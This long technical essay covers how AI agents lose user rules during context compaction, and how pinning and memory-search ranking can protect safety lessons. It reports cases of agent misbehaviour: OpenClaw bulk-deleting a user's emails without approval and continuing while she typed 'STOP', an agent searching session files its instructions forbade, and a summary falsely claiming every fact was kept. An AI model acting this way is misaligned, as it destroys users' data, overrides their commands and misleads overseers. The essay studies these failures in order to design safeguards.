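Instructions to the summariser usually focus more on the task than on limits on how to do it. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks for whatever would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A standing rule doesn't fit well under any of these headings. If the agent has obeyed the rule so far, the history probably contains little trace of it, because it caused no errors or unfinished work. In the billing example, "Find the old tables and remove those nobody uses" would be a fair summary of the task, but an agent that followed it would delete the company's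 invoices.

### The deleted emails

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent with access to her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts. She had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during it. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Her screenshots show it executing more commands as she typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called the incident a "rookie mistake".

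Yue had given the instruction only in the chat. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* that the agent later added it to MEMORY.md, a file that compaction does not affect. VelvetShark, a maintainer of OpenClaw, tells users to put any lasting rule in such a file from the start.

Yue blamed compaction, but she was not certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. A lost instruction also does not explain why the agent carried on after she sent new messages telling it to stop.

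Wang and colleagues therefore recreated the situation under controlled conditions. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, and used the same compaction prompt as OpenClaw. Its inbox held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and compaction began at 100,000 tokens. A scripted user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. After compaction, the user wrote only messages like "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

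| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the constraint (37%). These percentages are less precise than they look, because the researchers continued each of 20 histories in five ways, so there were only 20 different summaries.

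In the other 47 sessions without the constraint, the agent deleted nothing. Anyone who counted only deletions would have assumed the constraint was still in place in those sessions.

Deletions still occurred in 13 sessions when the constraint was restated. In one, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The summaries may be part of the cause. One summary had changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam, so a restated rule would have appeared beside a task description that contradicted it.

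### How many constraints survive a summary

The same team built ConPACT, a larger test of side constraints, which are instructions that leave the task unchanged but limit how the agent may do it. Some concern safety, such as never sending an email without showing the user a draft, and others are preferences, such as using metric units. The researchers inserted each of 15 constraints into long histories of chats, tool use and online research, with 50 histories of each kind. They then ran compaction and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the summary still contained the constraint. A person who checked 50 of these judgements without seeing the model's answers agreed with all of them.

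On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but results varied widely between systems. GPT-5.4-mini kept about half, although the researchers tested it on fewer and longer histories. The other methods, which included three open-weight models and two techniques that only cut text, kept about 6%. With OpenClaw's prompt, which has a heading for constraints and preferences, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in research histories and 7% in chats. The team also collected 126 constraints that people wrote in real software issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

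| What changed | Model and histories | Constraints kept |
|---|---|---|
| Position: start, middle or end of the history | gpt-oss-120b, tool use | 36%, 57%, 80% |
| History halved to 50,000 tokens, constraint at the start | gpt-oss-120b, tool use | 36% → 59% |
| User calls the constraint important | gpt-oss-120b, tool use | 24% → 38% |
| Summariser told to keep every constraint | Qwen3-30B-A3B, chats | 3% → 38% |

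People often give safety rules at the start, where they are more likely to be left out of the summary. Wang and colleagues think later constraints do better because they are closer to the request for a summary at the end. Repeating a constraint also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, with no further gain after about 30. Developers who write their own summarising prompt should tell the model to keep constraints, because on Amazon's service a custom prompt replaces the default one.

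A model may do the right thing by chance after the constraint has gone, so the researchers also calculated effective retention:

effective retention = (c_after − c_without) / (c_best − c_without)

Here c_after is compliance after compaction, c_without is compliance with the full history but no constraint, and c_best is compliance when the researchers add the constraint after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt on tool-use histories, the three figures were 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%:

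(58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 ≈ 0.24

After compaction, the model chose the compliant answer 58.5% of the time. Each test question had only two answers, and the model chose the compliant one 46.1% of the time without ever seeing the constraint, so compliance rose by about a quarter of the possible improvement. Compaction doesn't explain all of the shortfall, since compliance was just 65.1% even with the constraint still in the full history.

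### What happens after many summaries

An agent that works for weeks in one session goes through many compactions, in which its history is summarised. *Delivery, Not Storage* reports a July 2026 test of this with Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent read ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, in a file that the experimenter then deleted. It then audited 64 source files, and its history went through 108 compactions.

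The first summary contained none of the ten facts, and neither did 105 of the others. The remaining two contained all ten, because one of the agent's searches had happened to bring the facts back into the context, but the facts were gone again after one more summary.

In a second run, the harness kept the facts in an external store and added them to the context after every compaction. All ten were in the context after each of the 138 compactions, although the final summary contained none of them. The audit plan was not in the store, and the agent lost track of it, skipping two of its sixteen phases and inventing a "Phase 52".

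Both final reports contained all ten facts, so a test of the final answer alone would have found no difference between the runs. However, the agent without a store had searched the harness's session files for the facts, which its instructions forbade. There was only one run of each kind, and the agents did not use the facts until the final report. A summariser might treat a rule differently if that rule governs the work.

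Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, compressed 20 sets of agent instructions that developers had published on GitHub. Their prompt asked for every safety rule to be kept word for word. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 halved the text using the compaction command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 53% of the safety rules survived. After five rounds of halving, 10% remained.

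Larger models did no better. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 45% of the rules after one round, compared with 52% for gpt-5.4-nano. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, because the researchers cut overlong summaries to the length limit before counting the rules, which would remove any rule near the end. The paper's limitations section also gives a lower range for survival after one round, 19–42%.

### When a lost rule changes what the agent does

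Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents broke a rule after their context was compacted. Each of nine tasks gave an agent a rule, then a long stretch of ordinary work, then a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was still in the context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that never received the rule broke it in 47% of cases. By the logic of effective retention, the rule kept (47 − 30) / 47, or about 36%, of its effect.

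Chen also checked whether long histories alone could explain the result. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had a long, unsummarised history. When it had a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. It never did so when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A team that changes its summarising model, which takes a single setting in Inspect, should therefore repeat its safety tests even if the agent stays the same.

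After compaction, violations of rules specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models tend to follow general norms without a reminder because they learned them in training. An agent might hesitate before deleting tables in a database called "production" without being reminded, but it would need the billing rule to know to hesitate over one called "reporting".

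Rules in the system prompt were safe because the harness left that prompt out of compaction. When the same rules entered the context from a memory file, violations rose by 45 points. Saving the billing rule in the store is therefore not enough, because the copy the agent has retrieved into its context can still disappear. According to Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, some rules load only when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction summarises them away with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must persist into the project's main instruction file, which the harness reloads after compaction.

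| Study | Models that wrote the summaries | Without a separate copy | With a separate copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.5-flash, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.6-27B | Agents broke 30% of rules | Agents broke none |
| *Delivery, Not Storage*, July 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | First summary held 0 of 10 facts | All 10 arrived every time |
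| Zerhoudi and colleagues, August 2026 | gpt-5.4-nano, gpt-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 | 45–53% of rules survived one halving | 100% survived |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2026, revised October | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-E4B, GPT-5.4-mini | 17% of constraints survived | 90–95% survived |

The studies disagree about how much a summary loses, probably because they used different histories, prompts and measures. They agree that a single summary can drop a rule and that keeping a separate copy of the rule prevents most of the loss. Chen found that shorter summaries and repeated rounds of summarising made the problem worse, as did Zerhoudi and colleagues. In Chen's test, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. People can also cause such losses deliberately. By November 2026, Claude Code's manual listed newer models, including Haiku 5.5, that none of the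 four studies had tested, so the exact percentages may already be out of date.

### Keeping a copy outside the summary

Wang and colleagues' extractor is a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that processes each user message as it arrives. It also receives the agent's previous message, to resolve references such as "that one", and the list of constraints found so far, to avoid duplicates. It checks whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated subject several turns later. If so, it adds a one-sentence version to the list, which the harness attaches to every summary. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

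The extractor was weakest on constraints about actions, keeping 88% of them compared with 97% of preferences. It also has instructions to discard one-off corrections and anything doubtful. This makes sense for formatting requests, but the opposite policy is better for safety lessons, because an unnecessary entry uses a few tokens, while a missing one could lead to the company losing its invoices.

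Rules that people state as facts are easy to miss. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that gpt-5.4-mini recognised every rule phrased as a command, but only 62% of those stated as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Recognition rose to 90% when they asked whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe. A user might well state a rule this way by saying "that one feeds live billing" without adding "never change it".

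Their own system labels each line, keeps the safety rules unchanged and checks that they are all there. It scored perfectly after one halving, but the test counted only rules that the classifier had labelled, so any rules it missed did not lower the score. On 200 medical scenarios, the system kept 95.5% of the safety statements, compared with 81% for a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cutting off the end of the text kept 93.5%, and the difference between this and the system's result was not statistically significant.

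For the reporting database, the procedure has four steps.

1. **Extract the rule before any summary.** As soon as the user corrects the agent, the harness runs the extractor, which should replace "that one" with the database's name and keep the duty to ask. Inspect by default warns the model to save important content before compaction, but that relies on the model to do it, and agents rarely use their memory tools voluntarily.
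2. **Store it apart.** The harness writes the full record to the memory store and adds the rule to a list that the summariser cannot edit.
3. **Restore it afterwards.** The harness adds the exact rule to the context after the summary. In Chen's tests the restored rules took up about 47 tokens. If the harness keeps track of which lessons it has already shown, it must clear that log after each compaction, or it will treat the billing rule as still in view.
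4. **Compare before and after.** The harness checks the new context against its list before the agent runs another command. If the rules don't all fit, it should stop and report this. On instruction files packed with rules, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that their system silently dropped an average of 57% of the rules when they switched this check off.

The comparison has to cover the whole rule. "Be careful with the reporting database" contains the right name but omits the duty to ask. Human reviewers judged that 28% of the rules passed by Zerhoudi and colleagues' automatic check had been weakened, mostly because a qualifier was missing. A statement in the summary that nothing was lost can't replace this comparison. In a pilot for *Delivery, Not Storage*, one summary included a statement that all ten facts had been kept, but it contained none of them.

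The harness should also check the next steps in the summary against the rule. If the summary ends with "delete the old tables in reporting", the agent will receive the restored rule together with an instruction to break it. Before the agent continues, the harness should change that line to "list the old tables in reporting and ask the user which to delete".

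## Choosing which lessons stay permanently in view

A harness that restores the billing rule after every compaction is treating it as a pinned lesson, which it always puts in the context without a search. Pinning removes the risk that a search misses the rule. But an agent that has worked for a company for a year may have hundreds of lessons, and models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grows. Someone therefore has to decide whether to pin each lesson, load it when the agent uses a certain file or tool, or leave it for a search to find.

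### What current products offer

Claude Code has all three options, according to Anthropic's documentation as of 24 November 2026. At the start of every session, it loads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that people write for a project. It also loads MEMORY.md, an index to the notes that the agent writes, but only the first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first. A path-scoped rule applies to a set of files and loads when the agent reads, writes or edits one of them. The detailed notes listed in the index load only when the agent opens them.

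When a user tells Claude to remember something, Claude saves the lesson in its own notes, unless the user asks for CLAUDE.md by name. So the billing rule would probably become one line in the index and a separate file with the details. If that line is "notes on the reporting database", each session starts with a pointer to the notes but not the rule that the agent has to ask.

A path-scoped rule may not load before an agent damages "reporting", because these rules respond to files and "reporting" is a database. An agent can connect to it and delete tables with one command, without opening any matching file. These rules used to load in fewer situations. In a June 2026 version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, they loaded only when Claude read a matching file, so creating a new one would not have loaded them.

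Cursor's *Rules*, as of 14 August 2026, describes four settings for the rules in its coding tool. A rule can apply always, when a matching file is in the context, when the agent judges it relevant, or when the user mentions it by name. If the agent judges relevance, it sees only a short description before deciding whether to read the rest, so the description has to work as the retrieval cue. Cursor also advises against writing rules for edge cases that rarely apply. That advice is reasonable for code style, but it would exclude the billing rule, which might matter twice a year.

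Letta, which makes software for agents with long-term memory, puts files from the top level of an agent's memory into the system prompt on every turn. According to Letta's *MemFS*, as of 4 December 2026, deeper folders stay out of the context until the agent follows an index to them, and search by meaning is optional. An earlier design divided memory into core memory, which was always visible, and archival memory, a vector database. Developers cannot pin anything stored in that database, and the agent has to query it, according to Letta's *Archival memory*. Letta has since marked the API for searching it as deprecated in *Search Archival Memory*.

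| Product | Always in the context | Loads on an event | Waits for the agent to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | CLAUDE.md; start of MEMORY.md | Path-scoped rules | Detailed notes |
| Cursor, August 2026 | "Always Apply" rules | Rules for matching files | Rules chosen by description |
| Letta, December 2026 | Top-level memory files | | Files in indexed folders |
| Letta, earlier design | Core memory | | Archival memory |

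### Why pinning everything fails

Space is a minor problem when lessons stay permanently in context. They use tokens in every session, according to lecture slides from UT Austin, but 500 lessons of 50 tokens each would take up only 25,000 tokens, and some context windows now hold a million. The larger problem is that the added lessons make the model follow its instructions less well.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as a required word or an exact closing sentence. By 80 rules, no model produced any response that followed every rule. This measure is strict, since a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would follow all of them in less than 2% of its responses. Eliav's rules also all applied to the same response, whereas most pinned lessons are irrelevant to any given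 command.

Moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message helped two of the models Eliav tested, hurt two and made no difference to one. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, while Letta uses the system prompt. These results give no general reason to prefer either placement.

Other studies scored each rule separately. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a 2025 test called IFScale, in which the best of 20 models included 68% of 500 required words in a business report. Kutomanov's own test uses simpler instructions, each telling the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 of these rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. A month later, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) used a different statistical model and estimated that seven language models, including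 GPT-4o mini, could handle 10 to 36 rules at a much looser standard of 50%. Because the estimates vary so much with the method, they are a poor guide to how many lessons a team can pin.

The models also changed words that no rule covered. In one analysis, 66% of the GPT-4o mini answers with this error also contained every replacement the rules required. A team that checks only whether its agent obeys pinned lessons would miss these unneeded changes.

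An October 2026 test of leading models is more encouraging. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write documents in which each section had its own constraints. They then added constraints to other sections and checked whether the original section got worse. The original section's score fell by only 0.4–1.5% with each step up in the number of constraints per section for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. It fell by 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

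The four larger models did worse when constraints applied to the whole document than when they applied to sections, even though there were far fewer whole-document constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.94 with section constraints and 0.66 with whole-document constraints, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88 and 0.65. The test involved writing documents rather than running commands, and a language model that agreed only moderately well with human graders scored part of it. Still, the results suggest that a strong model can follow a fair number of pinned lessons if each one specifies where it applies. For example, "Before changing the database 'reporting', ask the user" is limited to one database, while "always be careful with data" applies to everything.

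### Missing an instruction that is in view

A model can also miss a single instruction in a short prompt. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) treats this as a failure of prospective memory, the ability to remember to act without being asked. Mittal started with 90 prompts, each combining a writing task with a formatting instruction, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase. Mittal then kept the instruction the same and added more work to the prompt: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five maths problems or an article to summarise. The experiments covered three models and more than 8,000 prompts, and a program checked the formatting.

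| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Five maths problems, with reminder | 92.6% | 100.0% | 98.1% |

Across all the added tasks, compliance fell by 1 to 20 percentage points (2–21% in Mittal's abstract). The longest prompts averaged about 900 tokens, so neither compaction nor a failed search can explain the drop.

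To remind the model, Mittal put the instruction under a heading that called it important and ended the prompt by telling the model to remember it. Compliance rose to 90–100%, but the reminder probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The new prompts also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do, and with one maths problem their responses were about half as long. A second experiment compared matching prompts with and without the closing reminder, using one to five instructions at once. The closing reminder raised compliance by only 2–6 points on average, with effects ranging from a 20-point loss to a 25-point gain. One general reminder at the end of a long list of pinned lessons may therefore have little effect.

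Compliance fell most for instructions to do something at the end of the response. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, while compliance with bans on certain words hardly fell. With only six prompts for each kind of instruction, the exact figures mean little. Mittal's plausible explanation is that a ban on commas is relevant to every word the model writes, while a closing phrase matters only once, after hundreds of words about something else. The billing rule is like the closing phrase because it requires the agent to stop and ask at one particular moment, possibly after hours of unrelated work.

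### Why prohibitions need particular care

Most safety lessons are prohibitions, such as not revealing a password, not running untrusted code, or not changing the reporting database. Breaking a prohibition even once can cause permanent harm. Prohibitions are also hard to monitor, because an agent that is obeying one looks the same as an agent that has lost it from memory but hasn't yet had a reason to break it.

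*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether agents become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation grows. In 4,416 trials, 12 models worked through a scripted investigation of a faulty web application. At turn 2, the agent read a policy file containing three formatting requirements and five formatting prohibitions. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

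The headline result is that Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 while its compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. These figures describe one prohibition and one requirement. The other prohibitions held up better, as Gamage's results for the same model show:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
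| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gamage reports results for individual rules from only four of the models. Qwen 3.5 also used more bullet points as the conversation grew, but it did badly on a requirement too, ending its reports with the required tag in fewer than half of the trials. Nemotron's results went up and down. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of 363 trials. The title is therefore too general, since the study found only that some prohibitions decay in some models.

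Gamage and Mittal both found that models nearly always avoided forbidden words, the kind of prohibition that both tested, although they appear to disagree about prohibitions more broadly. Bullet points are different because models use them by habit, especially in a long report. Once an agent has broken the rule, its earlier lists also stay in the context as examples to copy, and Gamage accepts that this may have inflated the failure rates. A model may be most likely to break a prohibition that forbids what it would naturally do next. If so, the billing rule is at risk, because deleting old tables is the obvious response to a request to clear them out.

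Nobody knows how well these results carry over to safety rules. All eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage proposes testing rules such as "never reveal API keys" next. The agent also read its policy once, early on, so the policy was more like a lesson retrieved at the start of a session than one the harness repeats.

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at regular intervals, at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen. Those intervals are based on when compliance with the bullet-point rule falls to 50%. A rule that protects the company's invoices needs restating well before then. A team should choose the compliance rate it needs and measure when its own model falls below that rate. It should also test compliance with prohibitions directly. At turn 13, Mistral included the required incident number in every report but broke the bullet-point rule in 63% of them, so a monitor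 that checked only for the number would have missed every violation.

### A rule for deciding

The choice depends on how much harm a missed lesson would do, how often the lesson applies, how reliably an event can bring it up, and what another lesson in the context costs. For each option, the expected cost over 1,000 sessions is:

expected cost = f × h × (1 − v) + n × c

f is the number of sessions in which the lesson applies, h is the harm if the agent misses it, and v is the chance that the lesson is in the context in time. n is the number of sessions in which the harness loads the lesson, and c is the burden of having it in the context for one session. For a pinned lesson, v is 1 and n is 1,000. A lesson tied to a file or tool has a high v if its trigger is predictable, and a low n if the trigger is rare.

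The table applies this to three lessons. The first is the billing rule, and its trigger is the command that connects to "reporting". The second is not to edit a database migration (a script that changes a database's structure) once it has run. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* uses a lesson much like this one as its example of what suits a path-scoped rule. The third is not to email a supplier's old shared inbox, and its trigger is any use of the email tool. All the numbers are invented, including c = 5 cents, and the calculation ignores the small cost of loading a lesson that a search finds.

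| | Reporting database | Old migrations | Supplier's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions where it applies (f) | 5 | 30 | 1 |
| Harm if missed (h) | $20,000 | $200 | $30 |
| Chance that the trigger catches it | 90% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Sessions in which the trigger loads it | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| Chance that a search finds it | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| **Cost if pinned** | **$50** | $50 | $50 |
| **Cost if tied to the trigger** | $10,001 | **$32** | $20 |
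| **Cost if left to search** | $60,000 | $1,800 | **$9** |

The billing rule should be pinned. A trigger would have to catch 99.95% of cases to be the better option, and a script that reaches the database under another name would be enough to bring it below that rate. The migration rule belongs with the migration files, because the agent can hardly edit a migration without opening one. Search is good enough for the inbox rule, since a mistake would do little harm and the supplier's name will usually be in the request.

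The least reliable number in this calculation is c, because most of the cost of pinning a lesson comes from reduced compliance with the other lessons. Suppose that pinning one more lesson lowers compliance with the billing rule by a tenth of a percentage point. Over 1,000 sessions, that would cost 5 × $20,000 × 0.001 = $100, twice the pinning cost in the table. A lesson that looks harmless on its own can therefore be too expensive to pin alongside an important one, particularly with a small model or a list that is already long.

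The formula also assumes that the agent follows any lesson it can see. If it followed the pinned billing rule 90% of the time, the remaining failures would cost $10,000, and pinning would look no better than a perfectly obeyed trigger. For a lesson with this much at stake, the harness should keep one sentence permanently in the context and repeat it when the agent connects to "reporting". If a permission check outside the model later blocks such changes, the sentence can be unpinned. General norms that the model already follows from training don't need to be pinned either.

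Estimates of f from logs may be unreliable, because a lesson about a rare accident may not have applied even once in the past year. Pinning a lesson is the safer default when the harm would be permanent and nobody can name a reliable trigger.

The team also has to control who can unpin a lesson. Letta's *context repositories* describes agents that move files in and out of pinned memory as they learn, so an agent reorganizing its files could unpin the billing rule. In the core memory system described in Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, developers can prevent this by making a block read-only, which keeps its text in context but stops the agent from changing it.

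## Searching the memory store

Unpinned lessons stay in the store until a search returns them. Suppose the billing rule is unpinned and the agent saved it as one sentence: "Before changing anything in the database 'reporting', ask the user." The user then types "clear out old tables so the dashboard loads faster". A fuller record that listed later situations where the rule applies would give a search more to match.

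### One search, step by step

At the start of the session, the only query the harness has is the user's sentence. It embeds the sentence and compares it with every record by cosine. If the embedding model scales every list of numbers to length 1, the cosine formula reduces to a sum of products:

cos(q, m) = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + qₙmₙ

Real lists have hundreds or thousands of entries, and nobody can say what most of them stand for. Suppose instead that each list had three numbers, standing for dashboards, tables and everything else. The query is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a note about slow dashboard charts is (0.7, 0.25, 0.67), and the billing rule is (0.1, 0.55, 0.83). The note scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.71, and the rule scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.41. Most of the rule's content falls under "everything else", where the query has a zero.

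Many systems also run a keyword search, often with BM25, a formula that gives higher scores to records that share words with the query, especially rare words. Keyword search can matter more than embeddings when people ask about names and dates. In *MemPro* (2026), removing keyword search from a memory system cut accuracy from 84.9% to 72.3% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Removing embedding search cut it only to 82.6%.

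The harness then has two rankings and must combine them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *T-Mem*, use a common method called reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and adds up the places:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k₀ + rank of record d in each list)

The constant k₀, often set to 60, keeps a first-place rank on one list from dominating the total. The table applies the formula to four records with invented scores.

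| Record | Cosine | Place by embedding | Place by keywords | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow dashboard charts | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0.0328 |
| When to delete temporary tables | 0.64 | 2 | 2 | 0.0323 |
| Dislike of long loading times | 0.58 | 3 | 3 | 0.0317 |
| Billing rule | 0.41 | 4 | Not found | 0.0156 |

The billing rule shares no significant word with the request, so it gets points from only one list. Finally, the harness keeps only the top k notes. If k is 3, the model receives the other three notes and starts deleting without seeing the billing rule.

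Fusion can also lower the ranking of a lesson that has one excellent cue. A record in 50th place on both lists scores 2/110, or 0.0182. A record that comes first on one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.0164, so it ranks below the mediocre match.

### How recency pushes an unused lesson down

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated a small town of 25 characters, each with a store of memories. The system itself is now history, but its ranking formula shows what can happen to a rule about a rare accident:

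score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the query and the memory. A language model rates each memory's importance from 1 (such as brushing one's teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up). Recency is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of hours since the system last retrieved the memory, so a lesson that has gone unused for 30 days (720 hours) has a recency of about 0.027.

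| Record | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total | Total without recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow dashboard charts | 24 | 0.89 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| When to delete temporary tables | 72 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 1.74 | 1.04 |
| Dislike of long loading times | 48 | 0.79 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.67 | 0.88 |
| Billing rule | 720 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 1.34 | 1.31 |

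The importance rating would have put the billing rule first, but recency puts it last. Park and colleagues also rescaled each part of the score so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. With rescaling, the rule still ranks last among these four records when recency is included, but it ranks second when recency is left out.

When a search doesn't return the rule, the next search is less likely to return it. The three records that the system returned go back to a recency of 1, while the rule's recency continues to decay. A week later, those records would still have a recency of 0.43, even if nobody had used them again, and the rule would have 0.012. The rule's recency can't fall much further by then, so the rule is at a disadvantage mostly because the other records' recency resets each time the system returns them.

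Some designs also delete records they no longer retrieve. *Caching for the Future* (2026) describes a system that, at the end of each session, deletes records whose usefulness has decayed below a threshold, unless they link to many others. A developer who wants a recency term should apply it to facts that go out of date and exempt safety lessons.

People show a similar effect, which psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting: recalling some items can make related items harder to recall later. In the usual experiment, people study pairs such as FRUIT–orange, practise recalling some words from some of the categories, and later try to recall all the words. Leilani Goodmon and Michael Anderson reported in 2011 that people recalled 81% of the practised words, 68% of the words in unpractised categories, and only 55% of the unpractised words in practised categories.

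The mechanisms differ between people and agents, however. Psychologists disagree about whether people suppress the competing memories or the practised words get in the way, but in either case the memories that become harder to recall are related to the practised ones. The recency formula lowers the score of every record the system hasn't returned, even an unrelated one about the user's birthday. A store that ranks by similarity alone doesn't have this effect, and the billing rule scores 0.41 for this request however often the other notes have been returned. An engineer can also undo the effect in an agent by changing one line of the formula.

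### Crowded cues

A lesson can also become harder to retrieve because the store has grown. Olga Watkins and Michael Watkins described cue overload in 1975. People who learn several short lists of words from one category recall each new list less well, but their recall improves when the category changes. Watkins and Watkins argued that the category name had become a cue for too many words.

John Anderson had reported a related result in 1974. The more facts people had learned about a person or a place, the longer they took to recognise any one of those facts. Psychologists call this the fan effect, because the facts fan out from a shared idea. It mostly slowed people down, but they usually still got the answer right. An agent with a fixed k misses notes instead of slowing down. If 40 notes match "dashboard" about equally well and k is 3, 37 of them don't reach the model.

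In *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling*, Moon, Rosé and Stamper (2026) blamed the fan effect for ending an experiment in May 2026. A small language model had to solve biology problems using written knowledge from a store. Whenever it failed, a larger model read the log and added entries, each with a description of the goal and situation it applied to. The small model solved 27 problems this way, with about three rounds of additions for each, and the store grew to 188 entries. It then failed 150 times in a row on the 28th problem. The search increasingly missed the new entries and in several cases returned irrelevant ones.

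The explanation is plausible because the entries the researchers published have similar wording. But they ran the experiment once and did not try problem 28 with a smaller store, so the problem may instead have been harder or the new entries worse. Even so, 188 entries is a small store, and the larger model could run trial searches before it saved anything.

James Nairne's argument that a good cue singles out one memory suggests how to choose a query for a crowded store. In 2002 Nairne went as far as calling the importance of the match between cue and memory a myth. A simple ratio expresses the idea:

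chance of recalling m = match(q, m) / sum of match(q, every memory)

Suppose a store holds the billing rule and 19 other notes about databases, again with invented numbers. If the query is "database problem", all 20 notes might match at 0.8, which gives the billing rule a 5% chance of being retrieved. If the query is "reporting", the rule might match at only 0.5 and the others at 0.1. Its chance is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 19 × 0.1), or 21%, about four times as high despite the weaker match. Winston Goh and Sharon Lu tested the argument on people in 2012, using word pairs. They found that recall was better predicted by how well a cue singled out a word than by how closely it matched the word.

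Top-k search fits Nairne's account better than encoding specificity, because a record's rank depends on the other records' scores as well as its own. A cosine similarity of 0.6 may be enough to retrieve a note from a store of 50 but too low in a store of 5,000. An engineer testing whether the billing rule is retrieved should therefore use a copy of the full store and repeat the test as the store grows.

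### Requests that don't resemble the lesson

*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) presents a benchmark for cases in which a later question does not resemble the remark it depends on. In one example, a person says they are preparing for an important exam and want few distractions. Much later, they ask whether to start a new TV series. The question doesn't mention the exam, but a good answer takes it into account.

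The researchers removed surface overlap between the earlier remarks and the later questions. Language models wrote the remarks, and people kept those worth remembering. A model then wrote a question for each remark. The researchers scored every pair with BM25 and the embedding model MPNet, and discarded pairs that were too similar. People checked that each remaining question required the remark. The researchers inserted the remaining 401 pairs into the long conversations of ordinary LoCoMo, and another model judged whether each answer took the remark into account.

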